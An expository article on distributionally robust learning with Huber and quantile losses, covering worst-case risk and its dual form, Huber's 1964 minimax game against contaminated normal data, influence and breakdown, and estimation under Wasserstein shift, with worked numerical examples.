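# Distributionally robust learning with Huber and quantile losses: worst-case risk, its dual form, and protection against contaminated data

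## The losses, the worst-case risk and its dual

Distributionally robust learning fits a statistical model so that its average error stays low under every probability distribution in a chosen set, rather than only under the one estimated from the data. It draws on robust statistics and operations research. George Box, John Tukey, Peter Huber and others developed robust statistics from the 1950s on to find estimates that stay reliable when a few measurements are wrong. Operations research contributed the study of decisions when the distribution is only partly known. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace this study to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 analyzed how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

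The Huber loss and the quantile loss both appear often where these fields meet. The Huber loss grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. The quantile loss, also called the pinball or check loss, is linear on both sides of zero, with different slopes. Each can be derived from a game between a statistician who picks the model and an imaginary adversary who picks the distribution, or used as the loss in such a game.

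### Average loss and one bad value

Regression fits a rule that predicts a number y from inputs x. The rule has adjustable parameters θ, and each residual s is the observed value minus the prediction. A loss function assigns a loss to each residual, and fitting selects the θ with the smallest average loss over the data. In the simplest case there are no inputs, so the prediction is the same number θ for every observation y, and the residual is y − θ. Most of the differences between losses already appear in this case.

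For the five observations 0, 1, 2, 4 and 18, squared loss, (y − θ)², yields the mean, 5, because the average loss is smallest where the residuals sum to zero. Four of the observations lie below 5, and the fifth lies 13 above it. Its squared residual, 169, makes up more than three quarters of the total of 220. If a missing decimal point turns 18.00 into 1,800, the mean rises to 361.4. Absolute loss, |y − θ|, yields the median, which stays at 2 however large the top value grows.

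Statisticians measure this difference by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data whose corruption can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the mean of n observations has a breakdown point of 1/n. For the median of five observations, it is three fifths. The median is steadier because it discards almost everything except the order of the data, so replacing the 4 with a 10 does not change it.

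Huber's loss sits between the two. With a threshold δ > 0 it is

h_δ(s) = s²/2 when |s| ≤ δ, and h_δ(s) = δ|s| − δ²/2 when |s| > δ.

The constant −δ²/2 makes the pieces meet at the same height, and their slopes also match there. The slope is s inside the threshold and δ or −δ outside it. The estimate is therefore the θ at which the residuals, capped at δ in either direction, sum to zero. With δ = 3, the five observations give θ = 2.5. The residuals are then −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 15.5, which sum to zero once the last is capped at 3.

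| Threshold δ | Estimate from 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 | Estimate if 18 becomes 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 5 | 5 |
| none (squared loss) | 5 | 361.4 |

For this sample, any threshold up to 1 gives the median and any threshold from 13 up gives the mean. At δ = 13 the estimate equals the mean of the original data, and the slipped decimal point still does not change it, but the original 18 already pulls the estimate as far as it pulls the mean. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) proves more generally that the minimiser of expected Huber loss tends to the median as δ shrinks and to the mean as δ grows, and that changing the distribution function only at points farther than δ from the minimiser does not move the minimiser.

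Taggart also reports a practical reason for wanting such a compromise. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology needed a score for temperature forecasts. Its staff firmly preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and a miss of 4°C, and an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Mean absolute error reverses the first preference (an average loss of 1 against 0.8), and mean squared error reverses the second (40.5 against 40). Huber loss with δ = 3 matches both, with average losses of 0.5 against 1.5 and 11.25 against 13.5, and the bureau adopted it.

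The pinball loss with level τ, a number between 0 and 1, is

τs when s ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)s when s < 0.

Raising θ slightly reduces the loss at rate τ for every observation above θ and increases it at rate 1 − τ for every observation below. The two effects balance when a share τ of the data lies below θ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute loss, and the estimate is again the median. For the sample, the estimate is 4 at τ = 0.7 and 18, the suspect value itself, at τ = 0.9, where the slipped decimal point would raise the estimate to 1,800. Quantile regression therefore limits the harm from bad high values only while their share of the data is smaller than 1 − τ.

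### Both losses as a maximum over slopes

Both losses have a second form, which does much of the work in the duality arguments. For the Huber loss it is

h_δ(s) = max over |u| ≤ δ of (us − u²/2).

To check this, fix s and regard us − u²/2 as a function of u. It is a downward parabola with its top at u = s, where its height is s²/2. If |s| ≤ δ the top is within reach and the maximum is s²/2. If s > δ the parabola is still rising at the boundary, so the best permitted u is δ and the maximum is δs − δ²/2; the case s < −δ is the mirror image. For the pinball loss the form is

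max over τ − 1 ≤ u ≤ τ of us.

Here the expression is linear in u, so it reaches its maximum at an endpoint of the interval, which is τ when s is positive and τ − 1 when s is negative.

In each formula, the maximising u is the slope of the loss at s, so it measures how strongly that observation pulls on the estimate. Without the limit on u, the first formula gives s²/2 for every s, so squared loss is Huber loss with no limit on the slope. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) states the general fact that a convex loss has slopes no steeper than L exactly when its convex conjugate is finite only for |u| ≤ L. The conjugate at u is the supremum over s of u·s minus the loss at s. For the Huber loss it is u²/2 on [−δ, δ], for the pinball loss it is zero on [τ − 1, τ], and both are infinite elsewhere. Besides limiting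 the pull of outliers, the limit on the slope keeps the worst-case risk finite when an adversary may move probability mass a limited average distance.

*Shape Parameter Estimation* (Zheng, Aravkin and Ramamurthy, 2017) places both losses in a larger family, the piecewise linear-quadratic penalties. Each penalty is the maximum, over a region with flat sides, of a linear term minus a quadratic term. The pinball loss has a corner at zero, which makes it harder to optimise, so the paper's solver works directly with the expression inside the maximum, which is smooth.

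The slopes also give a first, small example of a dual problem. Fitting θ by Huber loss means minimising over θ the sum of the maxima over u₁, …, u₅ of uᵢ(yᵢ − θ) − uᵢ²/2, where each uᵢ lies between −δ and δ. The minimum and maximum can be exchanged because the expression is convex in θ and concave in the u's, and the u's range over a bounded set. The terms in θ add up to −θ(u₁ + … + u₅), so the minimum over θ is minus infinity unless the u's sum to zero. The dual problem is therefore to maximise the sum of uᵢyᵢ − uᵢ²/2 over slopes that lie between −δ and δ and sum to zero. The maximising slopes are the capped residuals. For the sample with δ = 3, they are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the maximum is 47.5, which equals the total Huber loss at θ = 2.5.

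One more loss joins the two. Aravkin, Kambadur and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Quantile Huber Regression for Efficient and Robust Estimation*, keep the slope interval of the pinball loss and put back a quadratic term with a weight κ > 0:

max over τ − 1 ≤ u ≤ τ of (us − κu²/2).

By the same argument as before, the quantile Huber loss is s²/(2κ) for residuals s between −κ(1 − τ) and κτ. Outside this interval it is linear, with slope τ on the right and τ − 1 on the left. Aravkin and colleagues attach τ to the negative residuals, so their formula is the mirror image of this one. Their reason for smoothing the pinball loss was statistical, since its corner makes the fitted model pass exactly through some of the data, which is undesirable when the data are noisy. According to *Level-set methods for convex optimization* (2016), the quantile Huber loss tends to the pinball loss as κ goes to zero,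 and setting τ = 0.5 recovers the Huber loss with threshold κ/2, up to a constant factor.

Taggart uses a different asymmetric version, in which both the curvature and the outer slopes differ on the two sides of zero. As the thresholds grow, the minimiser of the quantile Huber loss approaches the mean for every τ, whereas the minimiser of Taggart's loss approaches an expectile, which minimises a squared loss that weights errors of one sign more heavily.

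### An adversary who picks the distribution

Everything so far averages over the data in hand. Let Z stand for one data point, ℓ(θ, Z) for the loss of model θ on it, and E_Q for an average over the distribution Q. The statistician would like E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)] to be small for the distribution that matters, and does not know which one that is. An ambiguity set A is the set of distributions from which the adversary may choose. The worst-case risk of a fixed model is the largest expected loss over that set,

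R(θ) = sup over Q in A of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)],

and distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, means choosing the θ that minimises R(θ). If A holds one distribution, this is ordinary expected loss. If A holds every distribution, the adversary puts all the mass on the single worst data point, and the method is plain robust optimization. Kuhn and colleagues present DRO as a way between these extremes, the second of which tends to be too cautious for practical use.

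Researchers build ambiguity sets in four standard ways. The first is to fix a few averages, such as the mean and the variance. This is convenient, but very different distributions can share the same averages, so no amount of data shrinks the set to a single distribution. The second is Huber contamination, in which the data come from (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the distribution of interest, H is unknown and ε is the contaminated fraction. The third is to allow for biased sampling, with a bound Γ on how uneven the sampling can be. The fourth is to include every distribution within a radius r of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one, which puts weight 1/n on each of n observations.

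The radius can be measured in total variation or Wasserstein distance. Total variation distance is the smallest share of probability mass that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the mass moves. The type-p distance is the p-th root of the smallest possible average of the p-th power of the distance moved. If the 18 in the sample is replaced by a second 4, a fifth of the mass moves by 14, so the total variation distance is 0.2, the type-1 Wasserstein distance is 14/5 = 2.8, and the type-2 distance is about 6.3. If the 18 is replaced by 1,800, the total variation distance is still 0.2, but the type-1 Wasserstein distance is 356.4. A total variation ball therefore allows a few values to change drastically, while a small Wasserstein ball allows many values to change slightly.

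The worst-case distribution for a model θ is the member of A that maximises that model's expected loss. The least favourable distribution does not depend on θ. It is the member of A for which the lowest expected loss any model can achieve is highest. That loss is never larger than the minimum of R(θ), because knowing the distribution in advance cannot make the choice of model harder. When the two values are equal and both are attained, a robust model is also optimal for the least favourable distribution. One can therefore look for a robust model by guessing the least favourable distribution, fitting a model to it, and checking that no other member of A gives that model a higher expected loss.

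### The cheapest function above the loss

For a fixed θ, the adversary chooses a probability measure to maximise the expected loss, so the problem has infinitely many unknowns unless Z takes finitely many values. The objective is linear in the measure, since the expected loss under an equal mixture of two distributions is the average of the two expected losses. As in finite linear programming, a maximisation of this kind has a dual, which is a minimisation problem whose unknown is a function.

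Choose a class G of functions g, and let c(g) be the largest value of E_Q[g(Z)] over Q in A. Call c(g) the cost of g. The dual problem is to find the cheapest g in G that lies on or above the loss, g(z) ≥ ℓ(θ, z), at every possible data point z. Weak duality says that the cost of any such function is an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the proof takes two lines. For every Q in A and every g that lies above the loss,

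E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)] ≤ E_Q[g(Z)] ≤ c(g).

The left side does not depend on g and the right side does not depend on Q, so the largest value of the left side over Q, which is R(θ), is at most the smallest value of the right side over g.

For example, the parabola s²/2 lies on or above the Huber loss for every s. If every distribution available to the adversary has an average squared residual of at most v, then the expected value of the parabola is at most v/2, and so is the expected Huber loss. We get this bound without searching through the distributions. It is loose for large v, because the parabola is far above the linear parts of the loss, and a flatter function might give a tighter bound.

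The dual is useful only if G is chosen well. If G contains every function, it contains ℓ itself, whose worst-case average is R(θ), so the dual only restates the original problem. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Diehl and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about the class of all bounded measurable functions. If G contains only constants, the best choice is the highest value of the loss, and the bound is as pessimistic as plain robust optimization. A good class is flexible enough to fit the loss closely, and its functions have worst-case averages that are easy to compute. When A fixes the averages of functions f₁, …, f_k at the values m₁, …, m_k, the natural class consists of the combinations λ₀ + λ₁f₁ + … + λ_kf_k. Every Q in A gives such a function the same average, λ₀ + λ₁m₁ + … + λ_km_k. The dual then has only k + 1 unknowns, whereas the adversary's problem has infinitely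 many, but it also has infinitely many constraints, one for each z. When A limits a quantity instead of fixing it, the multiplier λ cannot be negative and acts as a penalty per unit of that quantity, such as a penalty on transport when A limits how far mass may travel.

Under strong duality, the optimal value of the dual equals R(θ). Kuhn and colleagues prove this for sets of distributions defined by constraints on averages, under three conditions. No distribution with finite averages of the fⱼ may have an expected loss of minus infinity; the permitted values of the averages must form a convex and compact set; and that set must include a point in the relative interior of the set of averages that distributions can produce. These conditions are sufficient, but not all are necessary. Compactness, for example, can be replaced by other conditions. If the conditions fail, the dual value is still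 never below R(θ), because weak duality requires none of them.

When the duality gap is zero, the minimum over θ of a maximum over distributions becomes a single joint minimisation over θ and g. The model can be arbitrarily complicated, because the equality holds for each θ separately. Zhu and colleagues note that their version of the theorem still holds when the loss is not convex in θ, although the outer minimisation may then be hard.

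Because the duality gap is zero, the dual solution also shows where the worst-case distribution can put its mass. Suppose Q⋆ attains the worst-case risk and g⋆ attains the dual minimum. Both inequalities in the proof of weak duality are then equalities, so g⋆(Z) − ℓ(θ, Z) has average zero under Q⋆. Since this difference is never negative, it is zero with probability one under Q⋆, which means Q⋆ puts mass only where g⋆ equals the loss. Those points need not be observations, so the constraint must hold at every possible z. A function that is at least as large as the loss at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 18 but smaller at 10 need not bound the risk of a distribution with mass at 10.

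### Contamination before the fit, shift after it

The adversary's distribution in an ambiguity set may represent either the distribution the data would have had without contamination or the distribution of the data on which the fitted model will be used. Blanchet and colleagues base their comparison of robust statistics and DRO on this difference, and Li and colleagues set it out on a timeline. The timeline starts with a clean distribution P, which contamination may change into P_train. The statistician fits θ to a sample from P_train. The model is then applied to data from a distribution P_test, which may differ from P.

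Training contamination is corruption of the data before the fit. It can act on the distribution. In Huber's mixture model, the adversary can add bad mass but cannot remove good mass. A total variation ball allows both and is strictly larger. A stronger adversary inspects the sample and then replaces any points it chooses, up to a fraction ε of them, with arbitrary values. Deployment shift is a change of distribution after the fit. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which a system is trained in one source environment and deployed in a different target environment.

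Deployment shift and training contamination differ in who moves first. Under deployment shift, the statistician chooses θ before the adversary replies, which gives the min-max problem of DRO, where θ is chosen to minimise the largest expected loss the adversary can cause. Under training contamination, the adversary corrupts the data before the statistician sees it. Blanchet and colleagues describe this as closer to a max-min game, and it leaves room for optimism because the statistician can try to undo the damage. They formalise the attempt as a min-min problem, which minimises the expected loss over both θ and a set of plausible clean versions of the data.

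The two attitudes can move an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the loss is squared error and the permitted distributions are those that delete one of the five observations and weight the other four equally. Under deployment shift, some fifth of the population may be missing when the model is used. The adversary answers each θ by deleting the observation that θ fits best. The optimal choice is θ = 5.25, the mean of 0, 1, 2 and 18, and the adversary's best reply is to delete the 4. Under training contamination, one of the five values is false. The statistician looks for the deletion that leaves the best fit, removes the 18, and gets 1.75. The plain mean is 5, so guarding against deployment shift has moved the estimate towards the outlier. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness of DRO when the training data are contaminated, because a worst-case average gives extra weight to the points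 with the largest losses, and false values are often among them.

If the 18 is a true value, the optimistic min-min estimate discards the only evidence of a long upper tail. Minimising over θ and the clean-up together is also usually a non-convex problem, as Blanchet and colleagues observe, while a worst-case average of convex losses stays convex.

The order of moves describes the estimate but not the method behind it. A statistician who must choose a method before any data arrive has to allow for the contamination that hurts that method most, so the problem is again min-max, this time over estimators. Blanchet and colleagues state optimal error rates in that form, as does Huber's 1964 theorem about normal data with a contaminated fraction. The formula for an ambiguity set also doesn't show whether the contamination comes before or after the decision. Huber used the mixture (1 − ε)P + εH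 for training data, whereas *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses contamination sets of the same kind against bad values that arrive after the decision. Because one model can face both problems, Li and colleagues give each its own parameter, a corrupted fraction for the training sample and a Wasserstein radius around the clean distribution for the shift. They ask that the method reduce to ordinary robust estimation when the radius is zero and to ordinary DRO when the fraction is zero.

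## Huber's 1964 game: normal data with a contaminated fraction

In 1964 Huber asked how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when most of them follow a normal distribution but a fraction ε may come from another distribution. He found that minimising what is now called the Huber loss gives the smallest worst-case variance, and he also identified the least favourable contamination.

### The moves and the payoff

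Each observation is θ plus noise, in units that give the normal part of the noise a standard deviation of 1. The adversary chooses the noise distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, with density φ, and H is any distribution symmetric about zero. The statistician chooses a score function ψ, which is the slope of the loss, and estimates θ by the value θ̂ at which the terms ψ(yᵢ − θ̂) sum to zero. Statisticians call θ̂ an M-estimate. The choice ψ(s) = s gives the mean, the sign of s gives the median, and s capped at ±k gives the Huber estimate with threshold k.

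The payoff to the adversary is the variance of the estimate in large samples. Write eᵢ for the noise in observation i. Close to the true θ, the sum of the ψ(yᵢ − θ̂) is roughly the sum of the ψ(eᵢ) minus (θ̂ − θ) times the sum of the ψ′(eᵢ). Setting this to zero shows that the error θ̂ − θ is roughly the average of ψ(eᵢ) divided by the average of ψ′(eᵢ). The numerator has variance E_F[ψ²]/n and the denominator settles at E_F[ψ′], so the variance of the estimate is about V/n, with

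V(ψ, F) = E_F[ψ²] / (E_F[ψ′])².

Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, proves this for symmetric convex losses and symmetric noise under mild conditions.

On clean normal data, V is 1 for the mean and π/2, about 1.57, for the median. With contamination, V for the mean is (1 − ε) + εE_H[e²], which has no upper limit. If 5% of the measurements have a standard deviation of 10, V for the mean is 5.95. For the median, V is 1/(4f(0)²), where f is the density of F. The adversary can lower f(0) only to (1 − ε)φ(0), so V for the median never exceeds π/(2(1 − ε)²), which is about 1.74 when ε is 5%.

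### Fisher information as a search over functions

For a fixed F with density f, there is a limit to how precise any score function can be. Integration by parts turns ∫ψ′f into −∫ψf′, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(∫ψ′f)² = (∫ψf′)² ≤ ∫ψ²f × ∫(f′)²/f.

The last integral is the Fisher information I(F). Rearranging gives V(ψ, F) ≥ 1/I(F), with equality when ψ is a multiple of −f′/f, which is the score function of maximum likelihood. Feng, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching*, give this argument and credit Huber and Ronchetti's textbook with the definition of Fisher information that follows from it:

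I(F) = sup over ψ of (∫ψ′dF)² / ∫ψ²dF.

The ratio does not change when ψ is multiplied by a constant. Multiplying ψ by c in the expression 2∫ψ′dF − ∫ψ²dF and choosing the best c gives exactly this ratio, so

I(F) = sup over ψ of E_F[2ψ′ − ψ²].

For each ψ, the expectation on the right is linear in F. The payoff V is not linear in F, because it is a ratio, but this second formula brings the game into the form of the general dual problem. The least favourable distribution is the contaminated normal with the smallest I(F), since even a statistician who knew F could not get below 1/I(F). Finding it means minimising over F a maximum over ψ. If the order can be exchanged, which the saddle point below confirms, the adversary answers each ψ by placing H where 2ψ′ − ψ² is lowest. The dual problem is then to maximise, over functions ψ,

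(1 − ε)E_Φ[2ψ′ − ψ²] + ε × inf over x of (2ψ′(x) − ψ(x)²).

Any ψ gives a lower bound on the information the adversary must leave in the data, just as any function above the loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

### The least favourable density

At the optimum, the contamination has mass only where 2ψ′ − ψ² reaches its lowest value. Call that value −k². To see what density this produces, put w = √f. The best score function against f is −f′/f = −2w′/w, and differentiating it gives 2ψ′ − ψ² = −4w″/w. Wherever there is contamination, therefore,

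w″ = (k²/4)w.

Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, derive the same equation differently. They write I(F) as 4∫(w′)² and attach multipliers to the constraints that f integrates to 1 and never falls below (1 − ε)φ.

The solutions are combinations of e^(kx/2) and e^(−kx/2). In the right tail only the decaying one has a finite integral, so f falls like e^(−kx) there, and the left tail mirrors it. In the middle there is no contamination. There f is (1 − ε)φ, its score is ψ(x) = x, and 2 − x² lies above −k², so the adversary would gain nothing by adding mass. The pieces meet without a corner, because cutting a corner in w with a short chord would lower ∫(w′)². The slope of log f is −x on the normal side and −k on the exponential side, which puts the join at x = k. The density is

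f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) when |x| ≤ k, and (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) when |x| > k.

Writing out φ(k) turns both lines into one formula, f₀(x) = (1 − ε)/√(2π) × exp(−h_k(x)), where h_k is the Huber loss with threshold k. The negative logarithm of the least favourable density f₀ is the Huber loss plus a constant, so minimising the Huber loss is maximum likelihood estimation for f₀.

Huber had expected f₀ to have much heavier tails. For ε = 0.05, its contaminating part is absent within 1.40 standard deviations of the centre, is densest near 2.5 and then decays exponentially. Bad values near 2.5 are harder to handle than remote ones because they blend into the tail of the good data. A statistician who knew that all the bad values were remote could discard them.

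### Checking the saddle point

Let ψ_k be the slope of the Huber loss with threshold k, and let F₀ be the distribution with density f₀. The pair (ψ_k, F₀) solves the game if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The adversary cannot raise V against ψ_k. The numerator, E_F[ψ_k²], is at most (1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ_k²] + εk², because ψ_k² never exceeds k². The expectation in the denominator is at least (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)), where Φ(−k) is the normal probability below −k, because ψ_k′ is 1 inside the threshold and 0 outside. Contamination that lies entirely outside [−k, k] reaches both limits at once, and the contamination in F₀ does so. The statistician cannot lower V against F₀ either, since ψ_k is −f₀′/f₀ and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound holds with equality. Hence

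V(ψ_k, F) ≤ V(ψ_k, F₀) ≤ V(ψ, F₀)

for every permitted F and ψ. The minimax variance equals the maximin variance, and both equal 1/I(F₀).

In the first inequality, any symmetric contamination beyond the threshold harms the Huber estimate by the same amount, whether the bad values lie at 3 standard deviations or at 3 million. F₀ is special because no score function can do better against it than Huber's.

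### The threshold and the guaranteed variance

The fraction ε determines k, because f₀ has to integrate to 1. The normal part contributes (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)) and the two tails together contribute (1 − ε) × 2φ(k)/k. Setting the total to 1 and rearranging gives

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

When ψ is the score function −f₀′/f₀, both E[ψ²] and E[ψ′] under F₀ equal the Fisher information. The guaranteed variance is therefore 1/[(1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k))].

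| Fraction ε | Threshold k | Guaranteed V, Huber | Guaranteed V, median | V of the Huber estimate on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| 0.02 | 1.72 | 1.12 | 1.64 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.94 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 1.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 2.82 | 3.21 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 5.93 | 6.28 | 1.29 |

At ε = 0.05, the estimate's variance on clean data is 5% higher than the mean's, but no symmetric contamination of that size can raise V above 1.26. The estimate approaches the mean as ε goes to zero and the median as ε goes to one. The exact value of ε matters little. If k = 1.40, the optimal value for ε = 0.05, but the true fraction is 10%, V is at most 1.51, close to the best possible bound of 1.49.

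The scale of the noise matters more. If the good data have standard deviation σ, the threshold in the original units is δ = kσ. The δ = 3 that gave an estimate of 2.5 for the sample 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 therefore suits 5% contamination when σ is about 2.1. Huber's theorem treats σ as known. At 5% contamination, guessing twice the true σ raises the worst-case variance from 1.26σ² to 1.49σ², and guessing half the true σ raises it to 1.35σ². In practice σ must be estimated from the same contaminated data, which Feng and colleagues describe as a non-trivial problem in regression.

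Loh states the result more generally, for any smooth symmetric central density g whose logarithm is concave. The best score function is then −g′/g capped at ±k, and the tails of the least favourable density are again exponential. Collins and Wiens (1985), in *Minimax Variance M-Estimators in ε-Contamination Models*, study central densities that do not meet this condition. Koenker and Gu work out an example with two humps, an equal mixture of normals centred at −2 and 2. Unless ε is tiny, the adversary adds mass between the humps as well as in the tails. The equation for w is the same there, but because the interval is bounded, the solution keeps both exponential terms, and the least favourable density has the shape of a squared hyperbolic cosine.

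Changing the neighbourhood changes the loss. A Kolmogorov ball contains every distribution whose cumulative distribution function stays within ε of the normal one, so the adversary can remove probability from the centre as well as add it to the tails. For small ε, Huber's solution has a score of ω tan(ωx/2) near zero, x in a middle band and a constant beyond it. Observations close to the centre have less influence on the estimate than under the Huber loss.

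If the noise in a regression is independent of the inputs, the large-sample covariance of the estimated coefficients is V times a matrix that depends only on the inputs, as Feng and colleagues set out. The best ψ for one dimension is then also best for the coefficients. But each observation affects the estimates through its input times ψ, so capping ψ does not protect against an input with a large error. This covariance formula fails when the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of observations.

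### Bias, influence and breakdown

The game's most restrictive assumption is that H is symmetric. Broken instruments and typing mistakes often produce errors in one direction, and the estimate then converges to a wrong value. If 5% of the data lie far above the rest, the Huber estimate with k = 1.40 is off by 0.088 standard deviations in the limit. This bias is as large as the standard error at about 160 observations. At 10,000 it is about eight times as large, so the guaranteed variance of 1.26 accounts for only a small part of the error.

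Loh proves that no translation-invariant estimator, meaning one that shifts by c when every observation shifts by c, has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. The median's bias is largest when all the contamination is on one side, which moves the median to the point b₀ where (1 − ε)Φ(b₀) = 1/2. At ε = 0.05, b₀ is 0.066. To see why no such estimator can do better, consider the distribution whose density is (1 − ε)φ(x) up to b₀ and the reflection of that curve about b₀ beyond it. Each half has mass 1/2, and the reflected half lies above (1 − ε)φ, so this is a contaminated normal with true centre 0. Its mirror image about zero is also a contaminated normal with true centre 0, and it equals the first distribution shifted by −2b₀. The estimator's limits under the two distributions must therefore differ by 2b₀, so it errs by at least b₀ on one of them.

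Under one-sided contamination of 5%, the median has a lower worst-case root-mean-square error than the Huber estimate from about 150 observations on, because its smaller bias then outweighs its larger variance. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar allow asymmetric contamination and minimise functions that increase with both variance and bias. This also yields confidence intervals of minimax length.

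Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis studied robustness under very small amounts of contamination. The influence function measures how fast an estimate moves as a tiny share of the data shifts to the point x. For an M-estimate centred at zero, it is ψ(x)/E_F[ψ′]. On clean normal data, a point's influence on the mean is x, which grows without limit, but its influence never exceeds about 1.25 on the median or 1.67 on the Huber estimate with k = 1.40.

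Hampel minimised the variance at the uncontaminated distribution subject to a cap on the influence. For normal data the solution is again ψ_k, as Loh (2023) explains in *Robust statistics*. Integration by parts turns E[ψ′] into the average of xψ(x), so after fixing the scale of ψ the task is to minimise the average of ψ² while holding the average of xψ(x) constant and keeping |ψ| below a bound. With a multiplier c, this means making ψ(x) as close as possible to cx at every x, and the closest permitted value is cx capped at the bound. The Huber estimate therefore solves Hampel's problem, where the share of bad data is infinitesimal, as well as Huber's, where the share is fixed.

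For small ε, the largest bias is about ε times the largest influence. At 5% contamination, this gives 0.063 for the median, compared with an exact value of 0.066. Hampel's textbook, on a page that Loh reproduces, gives the rule of thumb that this approximation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, the approximate bias is 13% too low at a quarter of the breakdown point and 27% too low at half.

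When δ is fixed in advance, the Huber estimate has the same breakdown point as the median. If the estimate were far from the good observations, each of them would pull it back with strength δ. A bad observation can pull no harder than that, so a majority of good observations keeps the estimate from moving arbitrarily far. Breakdown therefore requires corrupting about half the data, however large δ is. The estimate can still be inaccurate, because a very large δ lets a few bad observations move it a long way before the pull of the good ones balances theirs.

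### Convex losses fitted to the noise

Feng and colleagues remove the adversary and assume that the noise has a fixed but unknown density p₀. They look for the convex loss with the smallest V for that density. A convex loss has a slope that never decreases, so this means minimising V over increasing functions ψ (they reverse the sign and use decreasing ones). Up to scale, this is the same as maximising E[2ψ′ − ψ²], the expression from the dual problem above. Machine-learning researchers call its negative the score-matching objective, because the maximiser over all functions is the score −p₀′/p₀. Among increasing functions, the maximiser is the one closest to the score in mean square.

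If log p₀ is concave, the score is already increasing and the method loses no efficiency relative to maximum likelihood. Cauchy noise has tails so heavy that it has no mean. Its score, 2x/(1 + x²), rises and then falls back towards zero, so maximum likelihood almost ignores remote observations. The best increasing approximation follows this curve up to |x| of about 0.43 and then stays constant at about ±0.72, so the loss is shaped much like Huber's. It keeps 87.8% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood. Feng and colleagues prove that the slope of the optimal convex loss levels off when the tails are at least roughly as heavy as exponential ones. For some densities, requiring the loss to be convex loses all the efficiency.

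To use the method without knowing p₀, they start from a rough estimate of the coefficients, estimate the density of the residuals, compute the increasing approximation and minimise the resulting loss. When these steps use separate parts of the data, the estimate reaches the smallest large-sample variance possible with a convex loss. The method doesn't require choosing δ or σ. However, the loss is optimal for the noise that produced the data, contamination included, and has no guarantee over a set of distributions. The theory also requires either symmetric noise or a model with an intercept, and an intercept would absorb any one-sided contamination.

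### Small errors in every observation

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, replace Huber's adversary with one who can shift each observation's distribution by a type-2 Wasserstein distance of up to r. Their example is hospitals with different imaging methods, which change every tissue image slightly without creating outliers.

Capping residuals does not help against this adversary, because the adversary shifts the mean most by moving all the data. Suppose a share α of the data moves by the same distance in the same direction. If the average squared movement is limited to r², each of these observations can move r/√α, which shifts the mean by √α × r. With r = 0.1, moving all the data shifts the mean by 0.1, while moving only 5% of it under the same limit shifts the mean by 0.022.

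Chao and Dobriban prove that the sample mean is exactly minimax for squared error, at every r and every sample size, when the clean noise may have any shape with variance at most σ². If the adversary must add the same constant to every observation, the minimax risk is r² + σ²/n. If the adversary can see the whole sample and coordinate the changes, it is (r + σ/√n)². For n = 100, σ = 1 and r = 0.1, these risks are 0.02 and 0.04. In the coordinated case, a least favourable perturbation adds a multiple of the sample mean's error to every observation, which doubles the error in this example. Least squares is also exactly minimax for prediction error in linear regression with fixed inputs. But if the statistician knows that the noise is uniform, the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations beats the mean when r is small enough.

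Averaging also works for estimating a density. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports the exact rate for estimating a density at one point from data with Wasserstein contamination. For a one-dimensional density with smoothness 2 and type-2 distance, the squared error has the order of the larger of n^(−4/5) and r^(8/7). Earlier bounds placed the second exponent only between 1 and 8/5, and GPT-5 Pro suggested key steps for improving both bounds until they matched. Ordinary kernel smoothing, which is a local average, attains the rate once the statistician widens the smoothing window to suit r.

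### The least favourable density in empirical Bayes

Koenker and Gu use f₀ to estimate many unknown means θᵢ at once, each from a single observation xᵢ with standard normal noise. If the means come from a prior distribution G and f is the resulting density of the observations, the best estimate of θᵢ is the observation minus the score, xᵢ + f′(xᵢ)/f(xᵢ). Its average squared error is 1 − I(f), so the density with the least Fisher information is the hardest case here too. Empirical Bayes methods estimate G from the observations, and both the estimated prior and the assumption of normal noise may be wrong.

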